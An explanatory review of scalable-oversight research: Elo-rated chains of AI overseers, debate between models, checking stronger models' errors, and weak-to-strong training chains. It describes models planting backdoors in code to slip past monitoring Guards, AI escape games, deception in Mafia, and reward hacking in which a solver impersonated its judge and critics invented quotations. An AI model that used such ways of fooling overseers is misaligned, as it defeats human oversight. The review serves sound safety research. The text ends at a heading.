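They first tried the curve on a game that some models could master completely. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending their turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, since the next of these numbers is always within reach.

Each model read the rules and wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played one another. As expected, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Even on the upper plateau, first players had higher ratings than second players, because the rules favour whoever starts.

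The fit was worse among the weaker models. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings may reflect which answers people like as well as how capable a model is. Counting to 21 was also a favourable test, because skill has to level off in any game where models can find a perfect strategy.

### Mafia and Debate

In Mafia, the villagers must vote out the killer before only one villager is left. Models' game ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with their Arena ratings. The slope was steeper for villagers, so Engels and colleagues conclude that extra ability helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. They tested only one line-up, and the slopes might differ in games with several killers or villagers of mixed ability.

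The main results for Debate come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters made little difference. Both debaters are Houdinis (the models being overseen), so a stronger Houdini argues better for both the true answer and the false one, and the two improvements roughly cancel out.

Engels and colleagues call this promising, because a model that specialises in judging might stay reliable even against extremely persuasive debaters. They found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but on BoolQ, a fourth set with yes-or-no questions, judges improved very little with general ability. The setup also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

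### Why stronger models won more at Backdoor Code

Backdoor Code had the most worrying slopes, because extra general ability improved the Houdinis a great deal but barely helped the Guards. The Guards started well ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. If both trends continued, though, the Houdinis would eventually overtake the Guards.

Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better programmers, which makes the slopes less worrying. A Houdini must first plant a working fault that the original tests miss. Models of every ability often failed to do this, even with up to five attempts at each problem, though stronger models failed less often. Once a model had written a working backdoor, its general ability made no difference to its chance of getting past the Guard.

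Suppose, for example, that a Guard misses 60% of working backdoors, whoever wrote them. A model that writes a working backdoor on 30% of problems wins 18% of its games, and one that writes them on 80% of problems wins 48%. The second model's Houdini rating is 250 points higher, although it is no better at hiding flaws. A model that wrote one on every problem would win 60% of its games, and its rating would be only another 84 points higher.

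A straight line fitted to the first two models would keep rising past that limit, so predictions for much stronger Houdinis may be too pessimistic. They could also be too optimistic if models become better at hiding flaws at some higher level of ability. The backdoors in this game were mostly simple and often obvious to people, while real attacks can be spread over several files.

### Escape stories with one narrator

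In Wargames, the AI and its monitor each submit five actions per simulated month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates every game. The researchers ran 50 games for each pairing of 13 models. The fourteenth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play.

More capable Guards did better. The paper describes Houdini performance as mostly constant as capability increases, while the researchers' online summary describes a slow rise and a messier fit. Models of all abilities tried similar strategies, and the researchers think this may be why stronger Houdinis didn't escape more often.

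The narrator's habits could also explain it. A character called Dr. Anya Sharma, who seems to come from an online chat site, appeared in about 12% of the games, usually as the scientist the AI tried to manipulate. If the narrator tends to tell the same story, the ending may not depend much on how clever the AI's plan was. The researchers tried to make stronger Houdinis do better by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed. They also point out that describing an escape is different from carrying one out.

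### What the fitted lines predict

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to find the best chain in each game for a total gap of 400 points. They treated any line that sloped slightly downwards as flat.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating | Predicted chain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | About flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
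| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | About flat, or rises slowly | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code and Wargames, even the best chain does barely better than a chess player rated 400 points below their opponent. Predicted success rates fall further for stronger models, and according to the researchers' summary, success is close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

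Wargames has the lowest predicted success, even though its slopes favour the overseer, because escape rates were high overall and the Guards started from a poor position. Backdoor Code gives Guards a good start but poor slopes, and its predicted success is almost the same as that of Wargames. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight methods whose rules favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the model it checks.

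If the line for the overseen model were completely flat, an overseer would do as badly against a model of its own ability as against one 400 points stronger. The problem would be entirely the overseer's low ability. Putting weaker models between the overseer and the stronger model wouldn't help, because the first overseer would have the same chance of success at the first step. Developers would need a better first overseer or better rules.

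### Debate and the guessing judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Debate had the highest success rate of the four methods at a fixed gap. But at 51.7%, the judge has covered only about 3% of the distance from guessing (50%) to perfect accuracy. Making the debaters stronger doesn't lower the judge's accuracy much, because it helps both sides, but a weak judge doesn't learn much from stronger debaters either.

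Guessing would also do better than the predicted rate in Mafia. If every vote removed a player at random, the villagers would win about 47% of games that start with a killing and about 38% of games that start with a vote. Under the fitted lines, they would win at most 13.5% across a 400-point gap. Presumably a capable killer can turn the discussion against innocent villagers, so listening to it hurts the villagers more than it helps them.

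Elo's formula can predict success rates below what guessing would achieve. If the predicted fall to nearly zero includes Debate, it can't be right for a sensible judge, who could always toss a coin and be right half the time. Debate still wouldn't be a useful safety check at such gaps, because a chain of ten coin tosses would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

### Gaps that nobody tested

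No pair of models in the study was 400 points apart. In a game with all 14 models, 91 of the 196 pairings had a weaker Guard facing a stronger Houdini, but only eight of these had a gap of more than 200 points. The predictions extend the lines well beyond the results, to chains that the researchers never ran.

Errors in the Arena ratings matter more over such a narrow range. Random errors in the measure of general ability flatten a fitted slope, so the true slope may be positive for some of the flat lines. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, warn that human votes are noisy and tend to favour long or flattering answers. They prefer to rank models by results in games.

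Their results suggest there may be no single general ability to measure. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best of their models at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 was the only model to beat every opponent. For the nine models with published results in both games, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.12. A model's place on a general leaderboard might be an equally weak predictor of how well it catches hidden flaws.

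Narrower measures have problems too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that accuracy on the questions doesn't capture a debater's ability, since a debater defending a false answer has to argue persuasively against what it knows. Broad benchmarks at least cover more of the relevant skills. The study used the same debater throughout and only the judge's ability varied, so the results can't show what happens when debaters improve.

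Engels and colleagues also relied on instructions to make models deceptive, because they couldn't train the proprietary models to deceive. They acknowledge that instructions may understate what an adversarial model could do. A Houdini rating therefore reflects how fully a model complied with the instruction to deceive, as well as how capable it was of deceiving. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal was easy to notice, but partial compliance would have looked like poor deception. If stronger models complied less fully, the Houdini slopes would be too shallow.

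All the Guards were AI models, whereas the first overseer in a real chain is a person, so the four games don't measure that first step. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) similarly points out that ratings from games like Mafia compare models only with each other and can't be used to compare them with people.

### Honest mistakes are harder to spot in stronger models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the abilities of both solvers and checkers without asking any model to deceive. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and checked one another's solutions. A checker saw the problem and a solution, but not the right answer, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured each model's general ability by how many of the problems it could solve, rather than by people's preferences.

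Mistakes by stronger models were much harder to detect. As a checker, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3 32B, a drop equivalent to about 400 rating points. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

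This seems to conflict with Backdoor Code, where stronger models were no better at hiding flaws, but the flaws have different origins. A Houdini plants its flaw on purpose, while an honest model's flaws are the mistakes it failed to notice. As the model gets better at noticing obvious mistakes, a larger share of those that remain are subtle.

Better solvers were generally better checkers, but not on all problems. On hard mathematical problems, checkers levelled off at about 65% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong solutions. On hard problems in the other two subjects, more capable checkers did no better than weaker ones. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. These results suggest that on some tasks an overseer can't make up for a stronger opponent by gaining the same number of Elo points, although Elo's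 formula implies that it always can.

A checker can catch a smaller share of a model's errors and still let fewer through, if the model makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a weak model gets half of its answers wrong and the checker misses 32% of those errors. Then 16% of all its answers are undetected errors. If a stronger model gets 10% of its answers wrong and the checker misses 83% of those errors, about 8% of all its answers are undetected errors. Someone who just wants correct answers is better off with the stronger model.

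The detection rate matters much more for a scheming model, which may answer correctly almost all the time and choose the few occasions when it doesn't. If its deliberate flaws look like a strong model's honest mistakes, a weaker overseer will miss most of them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test deliberate flaws, and Engels and colleagues didn't find that stronger models hid them better, so it's unclear how far the comparison holds.

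### Separate skills for separate roles

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) also supports giving a model a different rating for each role. It introduces Mini-Mafia, a game with one killer, one detective who knows who the killer is, and one villager who must decide whom to believe. Each of ten models gets separate scores for deceiving, disclosing the truth, and detecting deception. A formula uses these 30 scores to predict the outcome for each of the 1,000 possible assignments of models to roles. On the 140 combinations that the researchers checked, its prediction error was 77% lower than that of random guessing.

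Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues studied 31,472 games of Werewolf, a larger version of Mafia with two killers among eight players. An ordinary rating mixes a model's skill with the luck of getting a role that tends to win, so they estimated each model's contribution in each role. Two Gemini 3 models did best overall and played well as both killers and villagers. GPT-5 mini played poorly in every role. These results fit the earlier finding that both sides of Mafia improve with ability, although the researchers didn't measure how results change with the capability gap between players.

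Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their team's chances of winning when they played the Seer, who secretly learns other players' identities. They apparently struggled to pass on what they knew without attracting suspicion. An overseer could have the same problem if it recognised a flaw but couldn't persuade the people who have to act on its report.

Overseers can also fail at checks that are well within their ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a monitoring task in which, at the clearest setting, a 20-line program could classify every case correctly. The models averaged 60.9%, not far above guessing, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though a sample of nine is too small to detect any but a large effect.

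Once the researchers told the models what to compare, accuracy rose to 99.7% or higher. For an average monitor, that is equivalent to over 900 rating points, more than three times the range of ability in Engels and colleagues' study. Clear instructions can therefore matter far more than a modest capability gap, but only when somebody knows what the overseer should look for.

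## Does debate help a weaker judge?

Researchers have studied debate more than any other way of giving an overseer an advantage. Engels and colleagues predicted that a judge would do barely better than chance across a 400-point gap. Other experiments have found much larger gains, no gain, and sometimes losses. The results depend mostly on what the judge already knows, how good the critic is, and whether the judge checks what it is told.

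Raising a judge's accuracy from 50% to 76% adds 200 rating points, but each step needs a lead of about 1,200 points for a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created a gap between debaters and judges by hiding the evidence from the judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. The judge saw only a question about the story and two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a tool checked that the quotations were genuine. In consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

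| What the judge had to go on | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate raised the model judge's rating by about 210 points over judging unaided, and the human judges' by about 280. When the model judge could read the story, it scored 92.5%, a gain of about 450 points. Debate therefore gave the model judge roughly half the benefit of reading the story.

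The researchers also gave debaters Elo ratings for persuasiveness, based on how often a judge sided with them, whether they defended the right or the wrong answer. They made 20 debaters from four models, many of them by having a model write several arguments and submitting the one that another model found most persuasive. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer.

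The judge does better as the debaters improve, which is what proponents of debate hope for. But hiding a story from the judge is an unusually favourable test, because a debater can quote a missing fact more easily than it can give the judge the ability to follow a difficult argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate, and its judges also couldn't see the story.

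### Judges who can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the judge and debaters differed only in ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

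Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline, which debate outperformed when the article was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. More capable debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than the one Khan and colleagues found.

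Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI models. The judge was just as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would also be right 90% of the time, but would never catch a mistake.

The judge did much better when a second model argued against the chosen answer. It accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected a few more right ones. That is a good trade-off for an overseer, whose main job is to catch errors.

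The researchers remained fairly optimistic about debate. Developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for a model. The debaters hadn't been trained to debate either.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, proposes a condition under which debate works. In its debates, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both may then make further speeches before the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither has to defend a claim it thinks is false. The paper compares this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

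The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids. Judges could see the full problem and solution. The researchers scored them with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores low even if most solutions are right.

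| Debaters and their judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks the work: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
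| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the difference. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, yet one gained 14 points and the other almost nothing.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. Because these two differences occurred together, the results can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

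In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. A chain of overseers needs this kind of improvement because approving a bad model does more damage than sending a good one back for review.

Almost all the gain came from one critique. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. On code, the researchers also tested whether debate helped only because it used more computing power. They added a second consultant who defended a separate solution, but debate still did better. The judge seems to have benefited from an independent check on the solution rather than from more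 argument.

The gain from debate also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5 35B judge got better at judging without a critic, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### Taking the critic's word for it

The same researchers added competition mathematics in June. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller than the gains in macro-F1, ranging from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

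One of the new gains disappears when debate is compared with showing the judge only the solution. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, in which a model defends its own work, and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw the solution without any speeches. In this case, debate only undid the harm done by consultancy. The three original successes are more convincing because debate beat showing the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

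The judges may also have relied on the critic more than the checking rates suggest, since a judge can work through an example and still agree with whatever the critic said. The Qwen3.5 35B judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classed correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because the problems that fool a critic are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge mostly just accepting its verdict.

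In this experiment, the critic had no incentive to mislead the judge, because it could agree with the proposer and wasn't trained to win. A reader of the post objected that the setup was a better-designed grader, not a test of oversight against an opponent. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and hope to study adversarial debates under training.

A chain of overseers would also need a critic. A useful critic must check better than the judge does, and a model that capable may not have passed a check itself yet. The obvious choice is another copy of the model under review. If the judge simply adopts that copy's verdict, an unchecked model is in effect approving itself.

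### People gained more than most models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., October 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one. Those in the debate experiment then read a debate about the statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

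Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of about 115 rating points. Consultancy had no significant effect, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after the debate, people were only somewhat better than a coin toss, but they were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of debate judges, accuracy was 61% across all answers and 75% across the 28% of answers given with at least 85% confidence.

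The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed it.

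The models, however, had less to gain from debate than people did. They had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, and all but Gemma were right at least 84% of the time before reading anything. People learned new facts from the debate, much like the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers instructed models to start with a particular belief, which was wrong half the time, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

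Only the first overseer in a chain is a person, so good results with human judges are evidence about just one step of a ten-step chain. Developers would have to test each model judge before relying on debate to help it. Adding judges may not solve the problem. Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three, perhaps partly because copies of a model share mistakes.

### Training debaters to win

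The debaters in most of these experiments had not been trained to debate. But the original proposal for debate was a training method that uses the judge's verdicts as the debaters' rewards. Training is a harder test of the judge, because a model can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward when the judge approved it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results,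 and they never trained the judge.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

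| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. The more useful result is probably that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers, developers couldn't see accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop training.

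The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. This made the judge much easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, but they tested judges on models that weren't training to persuade them, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

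### Critics who exploit the judge

A trained critic can also learn to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Telling the critic to be an honest broker did not change what it eventually learned. The researchers think that, unless developers restrict the players, debate training will by default teach them to exploit the judge's flaws.

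They contrast their results with another team's concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In a version with more turns, the critic would call a solution correct, then call it wrong in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

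So debate can train a better solver even while it makes the judge's verdicts worse. Developers who want only good mathematics might accept that, but it is unacceptable in a chain of overseers, which depends on the judge's verdicts.

Even an honest critic may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the DeepMind team rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When the team instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

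The team also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction with or without a critic. They call this a fairly mild test. Training might not so easily remove a bad aim that a model had learned earlier in training, particularly if the model could earn the same rewards by hiding it.

### Letting the models settle it themselves

Another approach replaces the contest with cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked two models that disagreed to look for the exact point their disagreement depended on. Each could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the judge then decided. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

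| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by almost 13 points. Debate was about as accurate as picking one of the two models' answers at random, and hearing two separate consultants was better than debate. Always taking the answer of whichever model was more accurate overall would have beaten all of these methods. This is a realistic alternative because developers often know which of two models is stronger.

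The judge had little influence on the result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Sometimes one model had persuaded the other to abandon the right answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge almost never caught it. They assume that the models are trying to find the truth, but this judge would also accept a bad answer that both models deliberately supported.

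The benefit of debate also depended on the judge's ability. With one pair of models, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points when the judge was weakest, but debate was ahead by about three points with stronger judges. Collaboration may work well for getting answers from honest models, but a chain needs an overseer that can notice when its models are dishonest.

### Why a small step leaves the critic less to add

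The case for a chain of overseers depends on small capability gaps, which make it easier for a judge to follow the work it checks. But a critic helps an honest judge mainly by noticing things the judge would have missed, and it notices fewer of them when the two are close in ability.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on its programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5 122B. It replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model and kept the transcripts the same.

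| Judge | Score after consultancy | Score after debate | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 |

The stronger judge gained about a quarter as much from debate as the weaker judge did, because it did better without help and the two scored almost the same after hearing the critic.

This affects how far apart the models in a chain should be. Suppose that a critic raises the judge to its own level but no further, so that debate cancels whatever capability gap there is. Let the total gap be 400 points, and let the rules give the overseer a 200-point advantage at equal ability. The chain formula then gives:

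| Steps | Success without a critic | Success if the critic cancels the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 25% | 58% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% |

Two steps are slightly better than one without a critic, but adding a critic removes the benefit of smaller gaps, so one step is then clearly best. A designer who relied on debate would therefore want each step to be as large as the judge could manage.

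Nobody knows how large the capability gap between judge and debaters should be for debate to help. Judges that were too weak got nothing from the critic, or even did worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate works best when the gap is intermediate. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models were too far behind. The researchers call the idea tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly, and people gained from debate even though they were presumably the furthest behind.

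Models that seem close in general ability can also differ widely on a particular task. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are neighbouring versions of one model, but their success rates on the logic puzzles differed by the equivalent of about 230 rating points, and debate helped that pair most. Developers can test for such a gap in advance by comparing the accuracy of the critic's and the judge's verdicts on problems with known answers. If the critic is no more accurate, they can expect little benefit from a debate between models that aren't being trained to win.

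During training, a critic may be useful even when the capability gap is small. In the DeepMind experiment, the trained solver was only about 70 rating points better at the mathematics than its judge, yet the critic made a large difference, mainly by stopping the solver from learning to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, although they cite another experiment in which improving the critic along with the solver added little. If they are right, the critic has to keep learning as the solver does, and developers have to prevent the critic from learning to fool the judge too.

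## Do errors grow, shrink or coincide from one model to the next?

The chain formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that no later model repairs an earlier mistake. Researchers can test both assumptions on chains of weak-to-strong training, in which each model learns from labels that the previous model wrote. These chains have no step that approves or rejects a model, but they show what happens to a mistake when the next model learns from it.

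### Four models and a set of chess puzzles

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran an early chain at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. The students nearly always did better than their teachers. To measure how much better, the researchers also trained a copy of each student on correct answers. If the teacher scores 40%, the student 50% and the copy 60%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

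On chess puzzles, where a model had to find the best first move, students only a little larger than their teachers could recover more than 40% of the gap, but students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Burns and colleagues therefore put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest and trained each on its predecessor's labels. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas it had flattened with direct training.

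In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. A wider gap hadn't reduced the share that students recovered on those tasks, so there was little for smaller steps to improve. In the chain formula, too, extra steps help only where a large gap does substantial harm. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping "alone will not be enough" to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

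The students copied some of their teachers' errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though the researchers had trained all of them to imitate their teachers. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because future models will probably represent human behaviour very well.

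### Learning which labels to trust

A newer chain filters the labels at each step. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, start from the idea that a model's internal activity can reveal whether its answer is right, even when its stated confidence doesn't. On chess puzzles their method works like this:

1. The teacher answers puzzles with known solutions. A small neural network reads the teacher's last layer at the final word of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
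2. The teacher answers new puzzles, and the network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers keep the 50,000 most trusted answers and train a larger student on them.
4. The student becomes the next teacher. It needs its own trust network, because its internal activity differs from its predecessor's.

The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet 95% of the answers that the network kept were right. At that rate, the teacher would have to attempt nearly 700,000 puzzles to produce as many right answers as the network kept, so the network must have discarded almost all of the teacher's answers.

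The chain had four models, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in that order. The table gives the share of test puzzles that the last three models solved after different kinds of training.

| Source of the labels | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest teacher, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Weakest teacher, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
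| 8B teacher, filtered | – | – | 46.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

For the 14B model, the chain alone added one point and the filter alone added six. Using both added another 4.1 points over the filter alone. About half of that gain came from having a larger teacher, since a single filtered step from the 8B model already reached 46.1%.

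In the first row, about 93% of the labels were presumably wrong, yet the 14B model still solved 38.1% of the puzzles. It had probably learned a good deal of chess before this training and mainly needed to learn how to answer. Without training on puzzles, all the models scored zero, often because they didn't write a valid move. A student would learn a consistent wrong rule from a systematic error, but not from errors scattered over many different wrong moves.

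Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested why filtered labels from a weak teacher beat correct answers, using the 14B model taught directly by the weakest teacher. The model scored 44.1% with the teacher's moves and 43.6% when the official solutions replaced them on the same 50,000 puzzles. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the network chose. These were easier than average, but their difficulty doesn't explain the result for the larger models, since random puzzles of the same difficulty, with unfiltered labels, gave the 14B model only 35.9%. A smaller part of the advantage came from moves that the puzzle set marked as wrong but a chess engine rated above the official answer.

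### What the filtered chain needed

This is the best evidence so far that a chain of models can gain skill at every step, but the experiment depended on correct answers throughout. The researchers briefly trained the teachers on 10,000 solved puzzles so that they would produce usable moves, and used more solved puzzles to train the trust networks. In one test, a trust network trained on 1,000 solved puzzles ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on 50,000. Such answers may not be available at the upper steps of a chain of overseers.

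A trust network can sometimes learn from easier material. Networks trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on other sets. But a network trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. So developers who can check a model's mathematics couldn't assume that a network trained on that work would also be a good guide to when to trust the model's safety research.

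The result also varied between families of models. With a teacher from the OLMo2 family, the filter raised the largest student's score from 38.3% to 41.5%, while correct answers raised it to 54.5%. The researchers ran the full chain only with Qwen3 models and only on chess.

No model in the chain tried to deceive anyone, and the scores measured chess skill. A trust network learns what internal activity accompanies a teacher's honest mistakes. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may have computed the right one, and its internal activity might be quite different.

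Filtering is also easier in training than in oversight. A teacher can skip nine puzzles out of ten without harm, because the student applies what it learns from the tenth to other problems. An overseer has to judge the particular model it is assigned, and if it declines the hard cases, someone else has to judge them.

### Mistakes that do and don't pass on

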